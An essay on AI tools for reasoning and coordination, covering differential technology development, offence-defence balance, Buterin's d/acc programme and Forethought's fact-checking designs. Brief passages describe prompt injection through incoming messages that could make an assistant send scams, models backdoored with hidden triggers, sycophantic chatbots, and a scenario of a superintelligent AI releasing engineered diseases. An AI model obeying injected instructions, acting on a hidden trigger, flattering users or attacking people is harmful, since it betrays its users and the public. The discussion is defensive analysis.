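# AI Tools for Better Reasoning and Coordination, and the Case for Building Defensive and Decentralised Technology First

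## What it means to build defensive tools for thinking and agreeing

An epistemic tool, such as an encyclopaedia, is meant to help people form more accurate beliefs or make better-informed decisions. The adjective comes from epistemics, the study of how people and societies form beliefs and how accurate those beliefs are. A coordination tool, such as a contract, is meant to help people or organisations find, make and keep agreements. Large language models, which are AI systems trained on text that can write, answer questions and hold a conversation, have made new tools of both kinds much easier to build. Developers now work on programs that check claims on social media, forecast political events or mediate between people who disagree.

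Elicit makes software for interpreting scientific literature. In an October 2025 talk, *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, its chief executive said that some projects of this kind aim to "raise the floor" by improving everybody's reasoning, while others aim to "raise the ceiling" by helping people understand more than any human does now. The speaker worried that AI may increase people's power to act, and to destroy, faster than it increases their power to understand what they are doing.

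Some researchers and funders conclude that society should deliberately speed up the development of these tools. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, includes them in d/acc, his programme to speed up defensive, decentralised technology. The research group Forethought has proposed specific tools for tracking what is true. Both build on an older idea about the order in which technologies arrive.

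### Choosing the order of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named that idea "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on threats to humanity's survival. He argued that bans are unreliable because somebody will probably develop any technology with large commercial value, and for some technologies, such as self-replicating nanorobots, a single breach could be fatal. He thought people have more influence over the speed and order in which technologies arrive, so they should slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, that means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

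Bostrom also outlined an early version of the case for epistemic and coordination tools. He identified technologies that reduce many risks at once, including intelligence augmentation and information technology, which can make people smarter "individually and collectively".

Twenty years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) rewrote the idea for policymakers in *Differential technology development*. They modelled it on climate policy, where advancing low-emission technology early reduces the harm from older, dirtier kinds. They also posted a summary, *differential technology development preprint on the concept*, on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. It sorts technologies into four groups. In the case of coal power, the power station is a risk-increasing technology. Equipment that captures carbon at the chimney is a safety technology, because it modifies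 the risky one. A sea wall is a defensive technology, because it reduces the damage without changing the power station. Solar panels are a substitute, with similar benefits and less risk. By the same sorting, a program that flags AI-written falsehoods is defensive, while training a chatbot to stop flattering its users is a safety measure.

The approach only works if people can foresee what a technology will do and can change its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues concluded that both are "sometimes viable", and they offered the principle as one lens among others. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), the peer-reviewed version, changed the name but kept the substance.

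Foresight seems to be the weaker of the two abilities, judging by the examples in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024). A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that no longer fears retaliation may be readier to strike first. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with advanced AI, or they might give companies and governments a way to dominate people. Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, found that well-informed people thought the answer was obvious in such cases but disagreed about what it was. He also noticed that Bostrom's own 2002 list of risk-reducing technologies included surveillance and superintelligence, which many people now regard as dangers. Flame-retardant building materials and aircraft safety engineering are clear cases because people already know how those technologies behave. For newer technologies, Nielsen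 recommends repeated, independent re-evaluation.

### The offence-defence balance

Calling something defensive requires a way to compare attack with protection. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, describe the offence-defence balance as the relative ease of attacking and defending against attacks. The usual measure is a ratio of costs. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome a defender who spends $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. Their more general measure inverts this ratio, dividing the defender's spending by the smallest attacking budget that would reach a chosen level of expected success. In the example it equals one third, and it rises as attack gets easier.

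The ratio can change as both sides spend more. A country that can afford to wall off only half its border has bought little safety, because an invader will go through the other half. If it doubles the budget and closes the gap, it gets much more than twice the protection. Before the Second World War, France built the Maginot Line along part of its eastern border but did not extend it along the border with Belgium, and lost to a German plan that exploited the omission. In simple models of ground invasions and of the search for undiscovered software flaws, Garfinkel and Dafoe found that growing investment on both sides first helps the attacker, who finds the gaps, and later helps the defender, who fills them.

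Some attacks leave no time to fill gaps in defences. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the example of an engineered pathogen, which copies itself and spreads while researchers are still looking for a cure. The paper therefore recommends spreading technology widely where the technology favours defence, and restricting it where it favours catastrophic attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more sceptical, because a strategy that relies on defence alone has to succeed against every weapon of mass destruction, which is a very strong requirement. That is a good reason not to rely on defensive technology for everything, but a much weaker reason not to build a particular defensive tool.

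Work on defence can also help attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI developed to counter AI-enabled threats may speed up the development of offensive capabilities and shift the balance between offence and defence in ways that are hard to predict. People also use "balance" to mean different things, including how likely attacks are, how much damage they do, and how difficult they are. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests spending less effort on deciding which side is ahead and more on moving the balance towards defence.

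### Why beliefs are harder to protect than borders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) compares flaws in software with weaknesses in social life. Programmers can often repair a software flaw within weeks, with a fix that closes the hole completely and that computers install automatically. The paper also describes a fraud in which criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful, shared by everyone, and impossible to remove with an update. Telling the public to be more suspicious also has a drawback, since people who learn to distrust fakes may come to distrust what is true.

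A second difficulty is that the ability to persuade, unlike a wall, can be used for attack as well as defence. To persuade a worried parent that a vaccine is safe, a chatbot has to find out what the parent fears, choose evidence that addresses it and explain the answer in plain, confident language. The same abilities would help it sell a fake cure. Experiments in which chatbots changed people's beliefs about conspiracies and politics therefore leave open whether the technology is protective. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) catalogued the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims so that people could learn to spot them. They acknowledged that the catalogue could also help someone write more persuasive falsehoods.

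### Symmetric and asymmetric weapons

Scott Alexander introduced terms for this difficulty in his 2017 Slate Star Codex essay *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*. He was answering writers who had decided that facts do not change minds and who recommended engaging documentaries or emotional appeals. Alexander objected that the other side can make documentaries too. If a health institute films a smoker with lung cancer, a tobacco company can film a man whose cancer came from asbestos. He assumed that if the film-makers are equally good, both films will convince people, whatever the facts are. He called such methods symmetric weapons, a class in which he included violence and rhetoric, and argued that whoever wins with them wins by luck.

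He argued that logical debate is an asymmetric weapon because the side that is right can bring stronger evidence. But this holds only when everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise, which he said "may or may not ever happen in real life". He also wrote of "good guys" and "bad guys", but well-meaning people can be mistaken. The narrower term "truth-favouring" avoids that problem by describing a tool that works better for someone defending a true claim than for someone defending a false one.

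Suppose a listener hears 100 claims, 50 true and 50 false, and cannot tell which are which, so they give each a 50% chance of being true. If skilled speakers can make a convincing case for 80% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones, the listener will hear 40 convincing cases for each kind. A convincing case therefore gives no information about whether a claim is true, and the listener should still give the claim a 50% chance.

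Now let the debate have rules that make lying harder, such as a duty to cite sources that the opponent can check. Speakers still succeed for 80% of truths, but for only 40% of falsehoods. The listener hears 40 convincing cases for truths and 20 for falsehoods. Of 60 convincing cases, 40 support something true, so belief should rise to 67%:

0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.67

A failed defence is also informative. Of the 40 claims that lack a convincing case, 10 are true, so when a speaker tries and fails to defend a claim convincingly, listeners should lower their belief in it to 25%.

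Only the ratio between the two success rates matters. If better speakers raised them from 80% and 40% to 90% and 45%, a convincing case would provide exactly as much evidence as before. The ratio can also favour falsehoods, a possibility Alexander discusses in a sequel, *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019). Important truths are often dull, as the journalist Tim Harford complained in an article that Alexander quotes, while anyone who invents a claim can make it as engaging as they like. If speakers succeeded for 40% of truths and 80% of falsehoods, a convincing case ought to lower belief from 50% to 33%, and a listener who trusted it would move away from the truth. Because the ratio depends on the setting, it has to be measured by giving both sides the same tool and comparing how each does.

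### Three meanings of better reasoning

Researchers who test these tools measure different things. Some measure whether people's beliefs become more accurate. Others measure discernment, the gap between how strongly people believe true claims and how strongly they believe false ones. A tool can improve one without improving the other. As an example, we can imagine three chatbots whose users start with 50% belief in every claim.

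| | Belief in true claims | Belief in false claims | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any conversation | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Chatbot that follows the evidence | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Chatbot that argues for every claim | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Chatbot that casts doubt on every claim | 40 | 40 | 0 |

All three change beliefs by the same ten points, but only the first raises discernment. The second can still improve average accuracy if most of the claims are true. With 90 true claims and 10 false ones, the average distance between belief and truth falls from 50 points to 42, even though users are no better at telling true claims from false ones. The third would look like a success in any experiment that tested only false claims.

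Guo and colleagues found something close to the third case in a test. They taught Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to recognise common persuasion strategies, and then had it rate claims on a seven-point scale. Its average rating of true claims dropped from 5.26 to 4.82 while its rating of false claims did not drop, which halved the gap between them from 0.88 to 0.44. When they added a short reminder that a persuasive claim may still be true, the gap widened to 1.96.

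People gained less, and among 749 American adults, the gap was only 0.23 points larger with the full briefing than with none, a difference that could be due to chance. For claims on topics they found unfamiliar, the difference was 0.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80), so the true effect could be close to zero. Belief in true claims was almost identical in every group, which is decent evidence that the training did not make people cynical.

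A third group of researchers studies whether people reason better once the tool is taken away. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news headlines and images were real or fake. A chatbot discussed the items with them and argued for the correct answer when they were wrong. With its help, their accuracy rose by 21% on average. After each conversation, participants judged new items alone, and they did 15.3% worse on this test in week 4 than at the start. Their performance on the unaided test before each conversation did not change significantly. The size of the decline is uncertain because the sample was small and each unaided test had only four new items, but there was no sign that a month of practice with the chatbot built a lasting skill.

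Losing a skill by relying on a tool matters more with some tools than with others. People who lose the habit of long division can usually find a calculator, and calculators are reliable. Someone who can judge news only with a chatbot's help depends on the chatbot being available and correct, and on whoever controls it.

Satisfaction and perceived helpfulness are easy to collect and easy to mistake for these three measurements, but both reward sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear. The talk by Elicit's chief executive gives the example of a model that states a probability, hears one counter-argument and announces that the user has changed its mind completely. A user may well enjoy that. Rani and colleagues also cite research in which people went along with a confident AI system because it sounded knowledgeable, and did less critical thinking of their own.

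Agreement is a harder case. On a question of fact, agreement is no evidence of accuracy, since a group can converge on a falsehood. The chatbot that argues for every claim, for example, would bring all its users to the same 60%. But people also need to decide what to do, such as how to divide a budget, and then an agreement that everyone accepts may be exactly what they wanted from a coordination tool. Even so, people can sign because they misunderstood the terms or because the mediator wore them down, and counting signatures would not reveal this.

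## Vitalik Buterin's programme of defensive and decentralised acceleration

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a "techno-optimist manifesto" that called for faster, market-driven technological progress. An online movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, was making much the same case. A month later, in *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) agreed about the benefits of technology but disagreed about how to achieve them. He doubted that the pursuit of profit would steer technology in the right direction. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar panels improved because decades of concern about the climate brought engineers and public money to the problem.

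He was just as uneasy about people who fear AI and want to put one trusted body in charge of it. Shortly before the essay appeared, OpenAI's board had tried to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, without explaining why, and employees had threatened to leave en masse. Buterin saw too many plans for saving the world that "involve giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". AI could also make such power harder to remove, because robot armies would end dictators' dependence on soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders.

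Buterin asked his followers whether they would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years or monopolised by a single group. He varied the platform and the monopolist, and the majority chose delay in all nine cases. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, pointed out that people who follow a cryptocurrency founder probably distrust central control to begin with.

Buterin called his alternative d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or "differential", which refers to the older idea of choosing the order in which technologies arrive.

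### Why easy defence might keep societies free

Buterin's central claim is that free societies do best where defence is easy. Switzerland gives most power to its cantons and decides major questions by referendum, and he credits its mountains with much of its survival. The peoples of Zomia, a highland region of Asia, also kept their independence on terrain that is hard for armies to cross. He describes the open Eurasian steppe as the opposite case. His later writing argues that where attack is easy, people either live with a constant risk of catastrophe or accept a protector, who may then stay in charge permanently.

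He applies the same reasoning to everyday policy. The faster a country can make vaccines, the less reason it has to pursue people who spread a disease. If browsers detect scams and readers have good tools for telling truth from falsehood, there is less to gain from censorship.

Part of this came from an experiment that went badly at Gitcoin Grants, which Buterin advised. In this scheme, members of the Ethereum community direct money to projects they consider valuable. Some of the money went to Twitter influencers whom other members thought harmful, so he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding. Many people hated the idea. He concluded that decentralised groups are bad at deciding whom to punish, which makes protection that needs no punishment especially useful to them.

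Three landscapes can illustrate the claim but cannot prove it. Mountains also protect local strongmen, who, as Buterin concedes, have room to steal and oppress when central power is far away.

### Four fields of defence

The essay divides defensive technology into four fields. Two deal with the physical world, one at a large scale and one at a microscopic scale, and two deal with computers and communication.

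| Field | Threats | Some of Buterin's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical | War, broken supply chains | Missile defence, satellite internet, tools for living without long supply chains |
| Biological | Natural and engineered pandemics | Air filtering, cheap tests, open-source vaccines |
| Cyber | Hacking, spam, loss of privacy | Secure chips in phones, ways to prove citizenship without revealing one's identity |
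| Information | Falsehoods, scams, manipulation | Community Notes, prediction markets, scam warnings |

The difference between cyber defence and information defence is how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. When someone empties another person's cryptocurrency wallet, the thief is obvious, whereas people disagree about whether a political post is misleading. Scams fall in between, and Buterin wants wallets and browsers to warn about them by default.

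Somebody still has to judge disputed cases, and d/acc rules out leaving this to a central authority, so Buterin thinks information defence has to draw on the knowledge of a large group. He favours Community Notes, which shows corrections on the social network X when users from across the political spectrum approve of them, and prediction markets, where people bet on future events.

Nielsen expected trouble with classifying technologies as offensive or defensive. He noted that a group can kill people by withholding a vaccine, yet nobody would call the vaccine offensive. People who spread misinformation often sincerely believe they are helping others, and some of what counts as misinformation today will be accepted tomorrow. Buterin's answer is that the idea of freedom also has blurred edges and is still worth defending. That answer works for vaccines and missiles, but Buterin defined information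 defence by disagreement about who is attacking, so even its central cases are unclear.

### What fails when one part is missing

Buterin (2025) explained the programme in *d/acc: one year later* by removing its parts one at a time. Without "defensive", it would become decentralised e/acc. Many groups would hold powerful technology, which might prevent a dictatorship, but they would all live under threat of attack until a disaster happened or a protector took over.

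Without decentralisation, safety depends on a central authority that may be the source of danger. Buterin's example is the Covid-19 pandemic, in which the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus is airborne. He also raises the disputed possibility that government-funded research caused the outbreak.

The programme includes "acceleration" because Buterin opposes holding technology back. He argues that delay leads to deaths and lost wealth, and that whoever cheats will get ahead. He grants that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have worked so far, but he doesn't think such restraint can last forever. Restraint has a somewhat better historical record than this suggests. Nielsen listed asbestos, the pesticide DDT and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer among the technologies that people have given up or restricted, even when profitable industries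 depended on them. Unlike those technologies, though, advanced AI might give a country a large advantage over its rivals.

The 2025 essay also added an axis running from "survive" to "thrive", to account for examples in the first essay that Buterin had admitted weren't really about defence. Polis, for instance, is software that finds points of agreement in large groups, which can be useful even without an attacker. It belongs on the thrive side because its designers assumed a reasonably cooperative group. Community Notes belongs on the survive side because it has to work among people who are trying to mislead one another. Prediction markets are useful in both settings.

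Buterin put them on one chart because they rest on similar ideas, and the algorithms of Community Notes and Polis are alike. But it would be a mistake to assume that test results from one end of the axis hold at the other, because a method that works among volunteers who want to agree may fail once somebody has a reason to cheat.

### What decentralisation requires of a reasoning tool

Buterin doesn't want a "singular elite" to decide what is true for everyone else. A tool that avoids this needs rules and data that outsiders can inspect. Balvi, a biological defence fund that grew out of a cryptocurrency windfall, requires the projects it supports to be open source. Buterin argues that closed development has damaged public trust in fields such as vaccines.

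The standard also rules out using a single model as judge. Buterin's most detailed alternative is deep funding, a method for dividing money among open-source projects. Human jurors compare pairs of projects and say which contributed more to some outcome, and by how much. Each juror sees only a small random sample of the comparisons. Anyone can submit an AI model that estimates the answers to all the comparisons, and the method uses the weighted combination of models that best fits the jurors' answers. A company that skewed its model in its own favour would lose influence if jurors happened to judge the comparisons it had skewed.

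The third requirement is that people can run the AI themselves. When an assistant runs on a company's servers, users' private questions go to those servers, and the company can change the assistant's behaviour at any time. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, Buterin (2026) described how he tries to avoid this. He runs Qwen3.5:35B, a freely downloadable Chinese language model, on a laptop. He keeps a copy of Wikipedia there too, so that fewer of his questions reach a search engine. The model works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can open only the files he has allowed.

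He also limits what the model can do without him. A small program lets it read his email and private messages, but he must approve each message it sends to anyone other than himself. The main danger is that an incoming message could contain hidden instructions that make the model send scams to his contacts. When he tested the program by asking for a scam email, the model refused the first time and warned him the second time. For cryptocurrency payments, he suggests letting the AI spend up to $100 a day without a person's confirmation.

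Buterin calls this a new form of two-factor confirmation, with the human and the language model as the two factors. Suppose the owner misses one scam in ten and the model also misses one in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one scam in a hundred gets past both:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

If the same scams fool both the owner and the model, one in ten still gets through, and the second check adds nothing. Buterin hopes that people and models "fail in distinct ways". An owner who approves whatever the model recommends would lose the benefit of a second check, because only the model would be checking.

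Local AI has clear limits. Buterin's model gave the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back as 312.5 kilometres, when it is 2,768. It also failed repeatedly at a difficult piece of cryptographic code, which Claude, Anthropic's much larger model, solved at the first attempt. He considers laptops good enough for translation, transcription and summaries, but not for most programming or for what he calls "intellectual work", which presumably includes much reasoning. For harder questions, he proposes that the local model remove private details and pass the rest to a stronger model through a system that hides who is asking.

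Running a model at home also doesn't reveal how its developer trained it. Most "open" models are only open-weight, so people can download the finished model but not the data and code used to train it. Buterin warns that a developer could train a model to serve the developer's interests when it encounters a hidden trigger. He would like many groups to publish open-source scam detectors based on different values, so that users can choose whom to trust.

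### Who can change the tools, and who pays for them

Nielsen doubted that open source gives power to ordinary people. He can legally modify his web browser, for example, but hardly anyone has the skill or the time, so in practice he is stuck with what he is given. As people depend more on technology, he argued, its makers gain more control over them, however kind they are. He considered that advanced AI might rewrite software on request, but thought most people would struggle to specify what they wanted.

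AI has since weakened the part of this objection about programming skill. A model running on Buterin's laptop wrote a working flashcard application from a one-line request. But a good fact-checker is much harder to describe than a flashcard application, and a user who can't judge the result has little control over it.

Nielsen also asked who would pay for safety. It is often a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contribute, so markets supply too little of it. He wrote that the makers of Covid-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and he thought the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much. Buterin acknowledged in 2025 that avoiding central control "frustrates many traditional business models", and deep funding is one of his answers to this problem.

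Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people found start-ups, took a more commercial route with its def/acc programme. The name is short for "defensive acceleration" and doesn't mention decentralisation. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, recommended the programme to listeners in its interview with Buterin. Investors have more reason to fund protection that customers will buy, such as software that blocks fraud, than a free tool that makes public debate more accurate.

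### If powerful AI arrives before the defences

Critics in AI safety told Buterin that his programme might work over half a century, but that human-level AI could be three years away and superintelligence another three years after that. In that case, people would have to slow dangerous technology as well as speed up protective technology. Buterin called this the most compelling argument against his first essay and proposed two policies in response.

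The milder policy is legal liability for harm. Buterin prefers to place it mainly on the people who use an AI system, because they decide what it does. He would extend it to developers and to companies that offer AI as a service, because individual users may be unable to pay for a catastrophe. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI system hacks it and uses it to do catastrophic harm, which would give laboratories and data centres a financial reason to improve their defences before any attack. He considers liability more durable than rules tied to the cost of training a model. A Californian bill, SB-1047, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million.

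If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one to two years. Each industrial AI chip would contain a component that needs weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so nobody could quietly exempt a favoured company or army. The requirement would not apply to consumer devices.

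Buterin calls both of these replies temporary stopgaps, since what needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop five years later. Liability does little to restrain armed forces, which he thinks are the most likely source of an AI disaster. The pause also fits awkwardly with decentralisation. Because all three signatures are necessary, any one of the three bodies could stop most of the world's AI by withholding its own, which is convenient in an emergency but gives each body a great deal of power. Governments would also have to track the chips. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, defends a similar tracking scheme against critics who compared it to a "global panopticon".

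Alexander and Buterin disagree more sharply about who should be ahead when the danger comes. Alexander wants to keep open a "Plan C", in which safety-minded companies build a lead, pause at the critical point to make their AI safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replied by quoting Alexander's own essay on asymmetric weapons, arguing that a head start works equally well for anyone who has it and that most people in a conflict believe they are the good side. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he would instead build defences more widely, split up the weights of powerful models and give more people access to open-weight AI.

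Buterin himself argued in 2023 that distributing AI widely may not keep power balanced. Ethereum's developers had wanted to stop any single program from running most of the network, and it took deliberate effort to reduce the leading program's share from over 70% to under 45%. Buterin doubted that anyone could restore the balance once one AI system had pulled far ahead of people. Nielsen agreed, because markets for information often have one big winner.

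### Failures that allow no second try

Buterin's optimism relies on a pattern in which one generation of technology causes a problem and the next generation fixes it. Smog and the damaged ozone layer fit the pattern because people had decades to notice and respond. The pattern would fail for a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to develop a fix.

Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, took up an extreme case. *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, and in one of its endings a superintelligent AI releases a dozen engineered diseases in 2030 and kills almost everyone. Buterin objected that the attacker gains enormous powers in the story while everybody else's defences barely change. If the strongest AI can cover the world in factories by then, the second-strongest should be able to install air filters and sensors. He estimated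 that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5. Together:

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Buterin estimates that a reduction of that size would stop every airborne disease that exists today, including measles. But an engineered disease could spread faster, and an attacker could choose a method that nobody had prepared for. He argues that defences don't need to be perfect, because an AI system that already holds a powerful position may not risk an attack that has a high chance of partly failing.

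Deterrence of this kind works only against attackers with something to lose. It wouldn't stop an accident, or a small group that doesn't care whether it survives. Nielsen worried about "recipes for ruin", technologies that could end civilisation and would be easy to make if people knew how. He thinks that if they exist, the only sensible protection is never to discover them. He regards d/acc as a good start that leaves this problem unsolved, and nothing in Buterin's later essays really solves it.

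### Whether information favours the defender

Buterin's reply to *AI 2027* depends heavily on information defence, because filters and sensors are no use if an AI system has convinced people that they don't need them. He recommends a less uniform media environment, so that one source can't reach everyone, and personal AI that is loyal to its user. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have help from an analyser that is only "slightly less" intelligent. An early example of such personal AI is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone for suspicious links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumours.

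That could be enough where checking is easier than deceiving. Software can check links against a list of dangerous ones, and even a persuasive scammer has to supply a payment address, which can also be checked. But a skilled persuader can also mislead people by choosing which true statements to mention, and an analyser needs information about what was left out to detect this. Training may also favour the attacker, because developers of a manipulative system can measure whether people clicked, paid or voted as intended, whereas developers of a protective system have no comparable record of whether people changed their minds for good reasons.

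The insistence on local models widens the gap. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander puts the best open-weight models about six months behind the best closed ones, but those open-weight models are too large for most laptops. Someone who wants both privacy and protection may therefore face a persuader much more capable than their own analyser.

Buterin accepts that equipping everyone in time would be very difficult. He argues that if the crucial decisions all fall within a few years, it may be enough for politicians, civil servants and programmers to have good tools. In his experience, many of them already consult several AI systems. This goal is more realistic, but it would protect the people who hold power before anyone else.

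## Forethought's proposals for tools that track what is true

Buterin's information defence relies on tools that barely exist yet. Some of the most detailed designs for them come from Forethought. Buterin's first concern is who holds power, but Forethought came to the subject through its concern about existential risk, the risk that a catastrophe kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

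Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, argues that rapid AI progress is now the greatest source of existential risk, but that some uses of AI could reduce it. It sorts these uses into three classes. Epistemic applications, such as forecasting and fact-checking systems, help people see a danger coming. Coordination applications, such as automated negotiators, help them agree on a response. Risk-targeted applications carry the response out, for example by screening for attempts to make a pandemic virus.

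Unlike d/acc, Forethought's proposals do not require tools to be decentralised. But Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that some coordination tools could help a small clique take power and keep it. They also worry about tools for making binding commitments, which people could use for extortion or to bind humanity to a choice before it is wise enough to choose well.

### Why a few months might matter

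The two authors accept that companies will build most of the valuable applications soon after they become possible, so nobody is likely to bring one forward by decades. Extra effort might bring forward products with obvious commercial value by a few weeks or months, and tools that are less profitable or harder to imagine by many months or even years.

Small gains could still matter if AI is changing quickly. Suppose that AI capable of helping someone design a pathogen arrives in month 24, and a system that detects outbreaks early enough to contain them arrives in month 27. The world is exposed for three months. If extra work brings the detection system forward by two months, the exposure lasts one month, and if it brings the system forward by four months, there is no exposure.

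If the two inventions had been ten years apart, four months would have made little difference. The argument therefore works best when a danger and its remedy are due at about the same time, and someone has to know this in advance. It also fits an outbreak detector, which is meant to arrive before a particular danger, better than a fact-checking tool, which isn't. The case for the fact-checking tool depends more on its general usefulness than on changing which invention comes first.

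Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe four ways to speed up a tool's development and adoption. The first is to collect data and build tests for the task, such as a set of known decision-making errors that could teach an assistant to spot new ones. The second is to write scaffolding, the software around a model that divides a job into steps and gives the model what it needs for each. The next model may make this scaffolding obsolete, but it is still useful if it helps during a critical period. The third is to persuade AI companies and governments to give the application more computing power, which will matter more as AI does more of the research. The fourth is to remove barriers that have little to do with AI, such as an awkward interface or a lack of trust in the maker.

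A team can usually do these things without asking anyone, whereas delaying a dangerous technology often requires the people who want to build it to agree. This makes acceleration more practical, but it also removes a check. Nielsen found that well-informed people disagree about which technologies are protective, and a team that judges this wrongly can still go ahead. Computing power is an exception because its owners have to consent.

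The paper concludes that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should make this their focus now, and that more than half might reasonably do so later. It argues that a good tool can direct far more thinking than its makers could do themselves, that the field is under-explored, and that newcomers can work in parallel instead of competing for influence over a few political decisions. The 30% figure is a judgement rather than a calculation, and whether it is sensible depends on how many worthwhile projects still need people.

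### Notes on every page

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes five tools for "collective epistemics", meaning how a society shares information and works out what to trust. They are part of a larger Forethought series, *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), which also covers personal advisers, forecasting, negotiation and confidential inspection.

The first sketch would extend Community Notes, X's system of reader-approved corrections, to the whole web. Someone who opened a misleading article would see a small card with the missing context and links to sources. AI would write the card, and a second program would predict whether a large majority of that site's readers would find it helpful. The card could then appear before the article spread, and readers' ratings would show whether the prediction was right.

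Forethought guesses that each post would take about 1,000 tokens, the word fragments in which developers measure and price a model's work. That covers deciding whether a note is needed, thinking about its content and drafting it, and Forethought puts the cost at $0.01 to $0.10. Prices in September 2026 give a figure in the middle of this range. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, reported that OpenAI would charge $50 per million tokens of output for that model and $10 per million tokens of input:

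1,000 × $50 / 1,000,000 = $0.05

For a post with 10,000 readers, that is $0.000005 per reader.

The estimate leaves out the cost of having the fact-checker read the post and some sources, which developers also charge for. If it reads 20,000 tokens of source material, the input adds $0.20 and brings the total to $0.25 per post. This is still trivial for a widely read post, but a platform with 100 million new posts a day would pay $25 million a day to check them all, so it would have to choose which ones to check. The estimate also omits the cost of collecting ratings, withdrawing notes that turn out to be wrong, and checking images and video, which Forethought expects to be more expensive than text.

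Forethought considers adoption a bigger obstacle than money. Developers have built tools for annotating web pages, such as Hypothes.is, but most people have never used one. Users would also need to trust good notes without trusting misleading ones, and a propagandist's note could look exactly like a good one.

### Loaded language and poor track records

Community Notes deals mostly with serious errors. Rhetoric highlighting would catch smaller ones, such as selective quotation, insinuation, or citations that don't support the sentences they are attached to. A program would split a text into claims, fetch the works it cites, look for problems, and underline the most important ones, with a one-line explanation of each. Writers could run it on their own drafts.

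This is much more expensive than writing notes. Forethought assumes that a person reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences on each page, and that the program consults a model five times per sentence at 1,000 tokens a time:

30 × 20 × 5 × 1,000 = 3,000,000 tokens per hour

Forethought estimates a cost of one dollar to hundreds of dollars, depending on the model. If all 3 million tokens were output tokens from GPT-6 Astra, they would cost $150. Few people would pay that to read the news, but the cost would be reasonable if a publisher paid once for all its readers, or if a government analyst used the tool on an important briefing.

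A cheaper model wouldn't make a highlighter accurate. The highlighter could still make the same mistake as Guo and colleagues' Gemini model, which marked down true claims for being persuasive. If it underlined emotional language in an accurate report about a famine, readers might doubt that there was a famine.

Reliability tracking would rate speakers instead of individual statements. A program would collect a public figure's past statements, pick out factual claims, predictions and promises, and check them against primary sources and later events. It would give a separate rating for each type of statement, perhaps noting that someone is reliable on one topic and overpromises on another. Forethought estimates that one person's record would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars to produce.

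Much of that range depends on how many claims the program checks, and checking too few would give misleading results. If a commentator is right about 80 of 100 sampled claims, the true rate could plausibly be from about 71% to 87%, so the program could not reliably rank this person above someone who was right about 75.

The difficulty of a person's predictions also matters, because a commentator who predicts only what everyone expects can be right nearly every time, and one who attempts hard questions may be more worth hearing despite making more mistakes. Forethought suggests also recording who says interesting things and who deletes old claims that turned out to be wrong. For vague statements, it would average over the plausible meanings. On controversial subjects, it would let users choose which sources to trust, but then two users could see opposite ratings of the same politician, who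 would have less reason to fear either rating.

Forethought considers early versions of these tools technically feasible and expects opposition from people to be a bigger problem than the technology. Unreliable speakers would attack the ratings, perhaps by launching rival ones, and some might sue. Forethought's main protection against both is to publish the method so that outsiders can check it.

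### Testing the models and tracing the evidence

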